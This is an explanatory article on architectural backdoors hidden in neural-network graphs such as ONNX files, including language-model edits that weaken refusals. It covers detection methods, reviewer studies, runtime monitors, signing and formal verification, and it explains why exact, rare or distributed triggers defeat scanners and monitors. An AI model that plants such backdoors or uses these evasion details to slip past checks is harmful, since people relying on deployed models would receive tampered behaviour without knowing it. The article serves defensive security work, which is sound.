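The test works regardless of which operators the attacker used for the gate, but it also flags harmless models, such as game-playing models that receive a mask of allowed moves, or a denoising network that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the original picture. It also needs a record of which constants are weights, and ONNX files don't normally contain one.

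Some backdoors have no shortcut around the trained layers. HiddenLayer's German shepherd swap starts from the model's own scores, and the edits that weaken refusals add their signal halfway through the network, so it still passes through the later trained layers. Searching for routes from the input to the middle of the network would find the refusal edits, but it would also flag unmodified language models, which routinely send masks and word positions to every layer.

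Langford and colleagues narrow the search to the few kinds of data that a detector can interpret without knowing the weights. A reviewer can trace the raw input, the final scores and the output of any frozen layer forward through the graph, checking every node that uses them before the next trainable layer. This search covers the German shepherd swap and skips most of a typical graph.

A program can also calculate the range of values each node could produce. In the three-class example, t is between 0 and 1, so the added branch contributes between 0 and 100 to the first score. If the ordinary scores never exceed 20, that branch can outweigh the rest of the network and is worth examining. The same check flags legitimate masks that subtract 100,000,000 from the scores of forbidden moves. It may not flag Langford's payload, which is computed from the model's own scores and stays close to their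 usual size.

The calculated ranges are also often too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, then so is 1 − x, and multiplying the two ranges gives an upper limit of 1 for x × (1 − x), although the true maximum is 0.25. Over thousands of nodes, these overestimates can grow until the limits on the final scores are useless. Mathematical proofs avoid this problem when they cover one narrow property, as in the batch isolation checker, but Childress and colleagues note that proving a whole model free of backdoors is still too complex at realistic sizes.

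**Scanner rules.** The description of PAIT-ONNX-200, the rule that flagged the SoccerTwos files, mentions a parallel path. If the rule searches for such a path, it suits designs that use a separate path, such as HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor, but has the same difficulty with masks as any other search for shortcuts. There may be no parallel path when the logic is distributed or begins at the output. Without published error rates, a flag is a reason to trace the path and find out what it computes, and the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the graph is clean.

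### The meaning of "37%"

Reports on architectural backdoors often say that reviewers find only 37% of them. The figure comes from a study by Langford and colleagues of 11 people from one university's computer science department (five undergraduates, one graduate student and five PhD candidates). In the first task, participants spent a minute on each of two models' Python code and chose the model they preferred. In the 36 comparisons where one model had a backdoor, they chose that model 12 times. Their reasons were mostly simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

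In the second task, the researchers warned participants that the code might contain a backdoor and explained what a backdoor does. Each of the 11 participants then reviewed five models, with two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious. Of the 55 reviews, 30 were of backdoored models.

| Backdoored model | Reviews | Backdoor found |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
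| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

The 37% is a share of reviews (11 out of 30), not of people or backdoors. The paper prints the total as 10 and gives "10 out of 55 cases" in its text, but only 11 out of 30 matches both the individual rows and the percentage. Childress and colleagues describe the participants as "professional reviewers", although all were students.

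The detection rate depended heavily on the model. Participants found the backdoor in eight of the 11 reviews of EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, but in only three of the other 19. The SwinTransformer code replaced some instances of the letter x with Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look the same. The code editor highlighted these letters and displayed a warning, but only one of the six reviewers identified the backdoor. Even if all 30 reviews had been independent, finding 11 backdoors would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 56%.

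Participants also suspected a harmless component in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models. They most often suspected code that downloads trained weights from a link, followed by code that rescales an image using fixed numbers. They were unsure about half of the backdoors they found. Participants read Python code for two minutes, so we can infer little from the study about how well an experienced analyst would do with several hours to inspect an exported graph.

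Briglia and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 14 practitioners, three from industry. Each received a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models that handle pictures and text. In the first 15 minutes, before any warning, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of both models. After a warning and another five minutes, one participant found one of the two backdoors. The attack changed only 1% to 1.5% of each file, so a file-comparison program should have narrowed the search to a few dozen lines at most.

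Langford and colleagues also gave their six backdoored models to two chatbots in January 2024. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, found essentially none of the backdoors, although it flagged one of the lookalike letters as a possible typing error. Google's Bard found three with each of two simple prompts, and two with a prompt that included a definition and an example. Only Bard outperformed humans, although the researchers write in the abstract that language models in general do. Bard also flagged harmless components, and neither chatbot was tested on clean models. Both systems are now far out of date, so the test needs repeating on current models.

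### Detectors designed for trained-in backdoors

The standard methods for finding weight backdoors rely on assumptions that a graph backdoor can break.

| Method | Assumption | Why a graph backdoor can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs | The backdoor uses learned neurons | Fixed operators have no trained neurons to remove |
| Activation clustering groups training examples by the internal values they produce | The training data include triggered examples, which form a separate group | The attacker does not need to poison any data |
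| Trigger inversion searches for a small change that forces one answer | Getting closer to the trigger changes the output a little | An exact detector outputs 0 until the whole trigger is present |
| Random testing runs the model on many inputs | The trigger is common enough to occur by chance | The attacker can choose a very rare trigger |

Pruning is more useful if it removes nodes instead of neurons. In the three-class model, t is 0 for every clean picture. A tester who records every node's output on clean data would notice that t never changes. Replacing it with a constant 0 would remove the backdoor without changing the answers to clean pictures. But the tester might also remove a legitimate part that handles a rare case. The method would not work on the German shepherd swap, because its Max node produces different values all the time. Childress and colleagues also say that fine-grained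 pruning can disable simple single-path backdoors but not sophisticated or distributed ones.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known form of trigger inversion, searches for a patch that produces each possible answer. For a picture x, it tries x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where p is the patch and m sets where it appears and how strongly. The search makes m as small as possible, and an answer that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious. To improve the patch, Neural Cleanse measures how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel.

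An exact detector gives no such response. The token detector that Briglia and colleagues use computes sigmoid(100 × (0.5 − |z − τ|)), where z is the number of a token in the prompt and τ is that of the trigger token. An exact match gives sigmoid(50), almost 1, while the nearest wrong token gives sigmoid(−50), about 2 × 10⁻²². A near miss therefore gives a search no more to go on than a token on the other side of the vocabulary. A faint detector, such as the original checkerboard design, is easier to find because part of the trigger produces part of the signal.

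### How long random testing would take

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its backdoor requires three exact tokens at three fixed positions. A random text has a 1 in 32,000 chance of having the right token at each position, so it activates the backdoor on average once in 32,000³, or about 3.3 × 10¹³, attempts. A looser detector is much easier to activate. The table assumes texts of 1,000 random tokens and a computer that tests 1,000 texts per second.

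| What activates the backdoor | Average number of texts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens at fixed positions | 3.3 × 10¹³ | About 1,040 years |
| The same tokens side by side, anywhere in the text | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | About 1 year |
| The same tokens anywhere, in any order | 34,000 | 34 seconds |

The tester would also have to recognise a wrong answer. A fixed sentence would stand out, but a weakened refusal wouldn't, because random text contains no harmful request for the model to refuse.

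Tests with random pictures would easily find HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor, which ordinary photographs might never reveal. The backdoor accepts 18 of the 16.8 million colours at any of 50,176 positions, so a picture of random pixels contains 50,176 × 18 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.054 matching pixels on average. About one such picture in 19 would activate the backdoor, and the chance that at least one in 100 would do so is more than 99%. A tester who saw a small share of meaningless pictures labelled "tench" with near-total certainty would have a good clue.

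Reading the graph can be quicker than either kind of testing. If the detector compares the input with stored constants, an analyst may be able to read the trigger directly from them. With a weight backdoor, the analyst has to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour.

### Watching the model while it runs

A defender can also monitor the network as it runs and look for signs that an attacker has used the trigger. Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that compares each layer's output with the next layer's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.98. If a backdoor adds (0, 3) to the second list, the similarity falls to 0.29. The monitor learns the usual pattern of similarities from clean inputs and reports anything unusual.

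| Model and attack | Triggered inputs detected | Clean inputs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, biased image search | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, forced refusals | 500 of 500 | 2.6% |

For Qwen3-VL, a further analysis identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500 cases, so a single alert could lead an investigator to the trigger. But false alarms are a serious problem in a busy service. If one request in 100,000 contained the trigger, the monitor would produce about 2,600 false alerts for each real one. The researchers also tested the monitor only on their own attack, which disturbs the data between layers. A payload that changes only the final scores would leave those data unchanged.

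### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors are undetectable in a precise mathematical sense. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results, which differ in what the person checking the model can see.

If the tester can only send inputs and read answers, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model treats part of its input as a message with a signature and gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid. To find a triggering input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes no practical computer can do.

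Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe this construction as an extra component in the network's definition, which makes it a kind of graph backdoor. Bajcsy and Bros (2025), in *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, also simulate it by adding signature verification to the architecture. The guarantee therefore does not cover someone who can read the graph. A reviewer might notice and remove the verification logic, even though they could never produce an input that activates it.

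The other result covers a tester who can see everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a family of learning methods that pass the input through randomly chosen functions and train on the results. The attacker uses the prescribed data and algorithm but tampers with the random choices. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can distinguish the tampered choices from untampered ones. Inspecting the graph or analysing the weights would not help, and there is no clean original to compare against, because the attacker trained the model.

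Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. This holds for the settings in their proofs, but it does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable, and it does not cover an exported graph with an added red-pixel detector.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor that can't be found. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them. Loading the weights into trusted code would do this for a graph backdoor, whether it checks for a signature or for red pixels.

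## How can a user establish that a graph is the one its developer released?

A user who has a reference graph, meaning a trusted copy of the original, can avoid most of the difficulty of judging an unknown graph by comparing the two. When a scanner finds a node that adds a large number to one score, it must determine whether the node belongs to a legitimate mask or a backdoor. A comparison program only has to report that the reference graph has no such node. The comparison works however rare the trigger is and however the attacker disguised the gate. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, speaking about edited weights, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. The same is true of scans of graphs.

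A comparison also shows less than a successful scan would. A match means that the graph is the developer's, but the developer could have released it with a backdoor. A mismatch shows that the graph was changed, but not why. To check the flagged SoccerTwos files, for example, someone could export a similar model with a clean copy of ML-Agents. If that model had the same suspicious structure, the flags would not be evidence of tampering.

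### What each hash covers

The quickest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the data. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. What a match proves depends on which data the user hashed. The table uses the toy payment classifier, stored in a single ONNX file.

| Change | Hash of W1, B1, W2 and B2 | Hash of the nodes | Hash of the whole file |
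|---|---|---|---|
| Third node reads H instead of R | Same | Different | Different |
| beta set to 3 | Same | Different | Different |
| One number in W1 changed | Different | Same | Different |
| Free-form note rewritten | Same | Same | Different |

Hashing the weights and nodes separately can leave some stored values unchecked. Suppose the classifier also stored a limit of 500 as an initializer and sent every payment above it for review. If an attacker raised the limit to 5,000,000, neither of the first two hashes would change, because the limit is neither a learned weight nor a node. Together, the two hashes therefore have to cover every initializer.

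A hash of the whole file has no such gap, but large ONNX models often keep their weights in a separate file, in which case the user has to check both.

The user also has to get the correct hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who can replace a file in a repository can usually replace the hash on the same page. Schulz and colleagues propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, which companies could check each time they deploy a model. Somebody would have to maintain the registry, and each hash would match only the exact export it came from.

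### Signing and verifying a model

A digital signature ties the hashes to the person or company that published them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens (of HiddenLayer) and colleagues (2025), describes a single signature that covers all of a model's files, in any format.

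Signing can use an ordinary long-lived key, but a thief who steals the key can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived certificates instead. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and its method has five steps:

1. The developer's program hashes every file and lists the results in a manifest.
2. The developer proves their identity through a login service, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity. It lasts just long enough to sign one model.
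3. The program signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a log, where the company can look for signatures it did not make.
5. The developer uploads the model, with the signature in its own file.

To verify the model, the user tells the program whose signature to expect and which login service that signer uses. The program checks the certificate and the signature, hashes the downloaded files, and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Changing "R" to "H" in the toy graph would make that comparison fail.

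To verify a signature, the user must know in advance whose it should be. For Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* gives the expected identity as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the expected login service as IBM's own. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that copied the description of a real OpenAI model and installed software that stole data. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the number. They could have signed the files under their own identity, and a user who didn't check that identity would have seen a valid signature.

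### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular party signed them. If somebody edited the graph before then, the signature covers the edited graph. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends that developers sign a model both when training ends and when they publish it, because an insider could alter it in between.

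CoSAI also says signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious model hub altering a file. That is true only if users verify signatures themselves. Sigstore lets them rely on the hub's own check instead, and a dishonest hub could display "signed" next to any file.

A valid signature doesn't show that the file is the latest version either, since an attacker could offer an older signed release with a known fault. Nor does it protect the model after the check, so a malicious compiler or runtime extension can still alter a model that passed verification. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs model files at rest but does not cover the model's outputs. CoSAI recommends verifying again just before loading the model into memory, which catches changes to the stored file but not changes made by the program that loads it.

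### Who signs models now

Nvidia has adopted model signing most fully. CoSAI reports that every model Nvidia has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature, and Nvidia has built signing into its publishing process. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental.

OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) lists Google's model hub, Kaggle, as having integrated OMS, but then calls the work a prototype and an experiment. In that design, the hub automatically signs each upload with the uploader's identity. This is convenient, but an attacker who took over a developer's account would also get valid signatures.

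The software is also young, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labelled "Alpha" when it was released in October 2025. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and many public repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). A user therefore probably can't rely on finding a signature for most downloads.

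Schulz and colleagues reported ShadowLogic to the ONNX team and wrote in 2025 that the format had no built-in integrity check for the graph. It is unconfirmed whether ONNX has since added one. The format's optional hash of an external weight file doesn't protect the graph. An OMS signature works without any change to ONNX, because it is separate from the model and covers an ONNX file like any other.

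### Why an honest file can differ from its source

Hashes and signatures are less useful when the developer signed only the original model and the user receives a converted or optimised version. Optimisers merge, reorder and replace nodes to make a model faster, so even a legitimate conversion changes the hash.

A common optimisation merges a layer with the normalisation step that follows it. Suppose the layer computes n = 2x + 1, and the normalisation node computes y = 6 × (n − 3)/4 + 1. An optimiser can replace both with y = 3x − 2. For x = 5, both versions give 13. The new graph has one fewer node and different stored numbers, so even a hash of the weights no longer matches.

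Optimisers also have bugs. The ONNX Optimizer, the default tool for simplifying ONNX graphs, offers 47 kinds of change, called passes. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *OODTE*, ran it on 130 models from ONNX's collection and compared each model's outputs before and after optimisation. With the default passes, the optimizer crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 models (9.2%).

| Type of model | Tested | Outputs changed |
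|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 93 | 28 |
| Object detection and segmentation | 30 | 5 |
| Text | 7 | 1 |

None of these outputs should have changed, since the optimizer does not reduce the precision of the numbers. But the models' top-ranked answers stayed the same, and only lower-ranked answers and the positions of boxes around objects differed. Schulz and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the ONNX tools are fragile, but they give the number of models as "over 500" and don't mention that the top-ranked answers were unaffected.

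One of the faults could easily mislead a reviewer. A pass that should merge normalisation into the previous layer sometimes wrote out the normalisation formula as several new nodes instead. A reviewer comparing the result with the original would find unexplained arithmetic, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

### Comparing answers instead of nodes

Users could compare two models' answers instead of their nodes. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public models with four conversion tools and compared every decision on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 full-precision conversions reproduced every decision. A single changed decision after a full-precision conversion would therefore deserve investigation.

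Conversion to 8-bit numbers is less exact. In one case, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but 4.07% of its decisions changed. In cases where accuracy barely fell, most of the changes were on inputs that the original model had classified with low confidence. A changed decision is therefore more suspicious if the original model was confident.

This test is good at finding faulty conversions but not backdoors. A graph backdoor with an exact detector would pass unless the test inputs happened to include its trigger. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) reports that a single comparison can miss even some accidental graph errors, because they appear only when the model runs repeatedly, and recommends special tests for them. A backdoor that stores its state in a language model's cache could go undetected in a single run for the same reason.

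### Normalising two graphs

Comparing the nodes becomes easier if a program first rewrites both graphs in a standard form. It can convert them to the same opset, apply the same optimiser passes, put the nodes in a fixed order and give every value a new name based on its position. Here are the toy classifier and a tampered copy after renaming, with c1 to c4 as the stored constants:

```
Reference graph            Received graph
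v1 = Gemm(X, c1, c2)       v1 = Gemm(X, c1, c2)
v2 = Relu(v1)              v2 = Relu(v1)
v3 = Gemm(v2, c3, c4)      v3 = Gemm(v1, c3, c4)
v4 = ArgMax(v3)            v4 = ArgMax(v3)
```

Even if the received file used entirely different names, the comparison now shows only the moved edge. The program must also compare attributes and the contents of constants, or it would miss a change to beta.

In a real model, some harmless differences will remain because the normaliser has no rule for them, but a reviewer can then examine a few dozen nodes instead of several thousand. The normaliser must also be trustworthy, because a rule that treated two different calculations as equal could hide an edit, and a fault like the one in the ONNX Optimizer could create differences that neither file contained.

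### Repeating the conversion

If the developer published the original model, the user can convert it again with exactly the same tools and settings. If the new file is identical to the received copy, the received copy is what those tools produce. The operating system Debian checks its software this way, and over 96% of its packages passed in its tests.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether compressed language models in GGUF format could be reproduced. None of the 198 repositories they examined, which were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, recorded enough about the conversion for someone else to repeat it reliably. They tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories. Using only the published information, they matched one of the eight files bit for bit. When they supplied two missing settings, seven matched on ordinary PC processors.

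One missing setting specified the number format for each tensor, and the other controlled how the compiler rounds a × b + c. With three significant digits, a processor that rounds after each step computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 as 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while one that rounds only at the end gets 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088. Such small differences can change which compressed values the converter chooses.

Some conversions also use calibration data, which are measurements of how the model behaves on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated these measurements from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, and 141 of the model's 335 tensors changed, so the publisher has to supply the original measurements.

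These experiments concern weights in GGUF, which stores no graph. An ONNX graph might be easier to reproduce, because rounding changes its constants but usually not its nodes. A user could require the nodes to match exactly and allow small differences in the constants, but allowing those differences is risky. Liu and Tsai found that a carefully chosen edit to a model's weights could pass a statistical test designed to tolerate rounding, so they recommend exact matches.

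A signature from the company that converted the model can't replace repeating the conversion, because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file as easily as a clean one. The user also needs a clean copy of the conversion tool, since a malicious tool would insert the same edit both times and the two files would match. Repeating the conversion also won't reveal a backdoor in the original model, because a faithful conversion reproduces it.

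### Rebuilding from weights and reviewed code

A user can remove a graph backdoor without having to find it by moving the weights into reviewed architecture code and exporting a new graph, but this takes a lot of work for a large model. Somebody has to review the code and every setting it reads, such as the number of layers or the constants in the normalisation steps. A wrong setting may make the model slightly worse without causing an error, so the user has to compare the new model's scores with the published ones. The user then has to redo any optimisation, compression and compilation, and repeat the whole process for each new release.

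Merging layers adds another complication, because nobody can recover the original two formulas from y = 3x − 2, which many pairs could produce. The user can still write new code without the normalisation step and load the merged numbers, but that code also needs review.

The effort is easiest to justify for a common architecture whose code is already in a widely used library. A company that depends on a model with unusual custom code may find it easier to ask the developer for a signed export.

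### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a statement holds for every input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody has tested. For two graphs f and g, the statement might be:

```
For every input x in the set D:   |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε
```

If ε is 0, the graphs give identical results throughout D. A small positive ε allows for rounding.

The original payment classifier and the copy with one edge moved give identical scores for every payment (x₁, x₂) with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The first layer computes H = (x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₂ − x₁), and neither number in H can be negative for these payments, so Relu changes nothing. This proof covers infinitely many payments, but not (2, 1), where the graphs disagree. An attacker can put a trigger outside the set that a proof covers.

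A proof can also cover a single graph and the inputs close to a given one. If a proof showed that changing each colour value in a picture by at most 1 out of 255 could not alter the model's answer, it would rule out Ma and colleagues' nearly invisible trigger on that picture, but not a red square, which changes some pixels by much more.

Size is the main obstacle. Each number that enters Relu may be negative or positive, and a complete proof may have to consider both cases. Two numbers give four combinations, 20 give about a million, and 1,000 give about 10³⁰¹. Verification programs can skip many combinations, but large networks contain millions of such numbers. Childress and colleagues say compiled models are especially difficult because they can differ from their source.

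Narrower proofs, such as the one for batch isolation, are more practical. Researchers can also verify an optimiser's rules one at a time. If w, b, m, s, g and k stand for any numbers, with s not equal to 0, then:

```
g × (w·x + b − m)/s + k  =  (g·w/s)·x + (g × (b − m)/s + k)
```

This line proves that merging a layer with its normalisation is correct in exact arithmetic, however large the model is. If every step in an optimisation follows a proven rule, the final graph must compute the same function as the original. TensorRight, which *ProCerDCL* (2026) cites, automates such proofs. The user still needs a record of the steps, and the optimiser has to apply the rules correctly.

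*ProCerDCL* proposes a probabilistic method for checking compiler optimisations. Statistical guarantees need less computation but are poorly suited to detecting rare triggers. If two models agree on a million random inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about three in a million. A trigger made of three exact tokens at fixed positions would appear in random inputs far less often than that.

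### Each measure against four attackers

The table shows whether each measure would reveal or remove a graph edit that leaves the weights unchanged, assuming the attacker cannot sign as the developer and users have clean copies of any tools they run.

| Measure | Tampered upload | Malicious converter | Malicious compiler | Dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | No | No | No | No |
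| Developer's signature | Yes | Only if the developer signed a clean converted file | No | No |
| Comparison with the developer's graph | Yes | Yes, if the reference is from before the conversion | Only if the user can recover the compiled graph | No |
| Comparison of answers | Only if a test contains the trigger | Only if a test contains the trigger | Only if a test contains the trigger | No |
| Repeated conversion | Yes | Yes | Only if the user also repeats the compilation | No |
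| Rebuilding from weights | Yes | Yes | Only if the user also recompiles | Yes, if the code is independent or the review finds the edit |
| Proof that two graphs are equivalent | Yes, for the inputs it covers | Yes, for the inputs it covers | Only if it covers the compiled program | No |
| Scanner or human reviewer | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |

A malicious compiler such as the one in ImpNet defeats most of these measures because it acts after the user has checked the graph. A company can reduce this risk by building the compiler from reviewed source, compiling the model in-house and signing the result. It can verify the signature each time it loads the compiled file.

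A reference graph is useless against a dishonest developer, because the developer supplied it. Rebuilding the graph from independently written architecture code removes any edits the developer made to it, but the developer also trained the weights and could have put a backdoor there instead.
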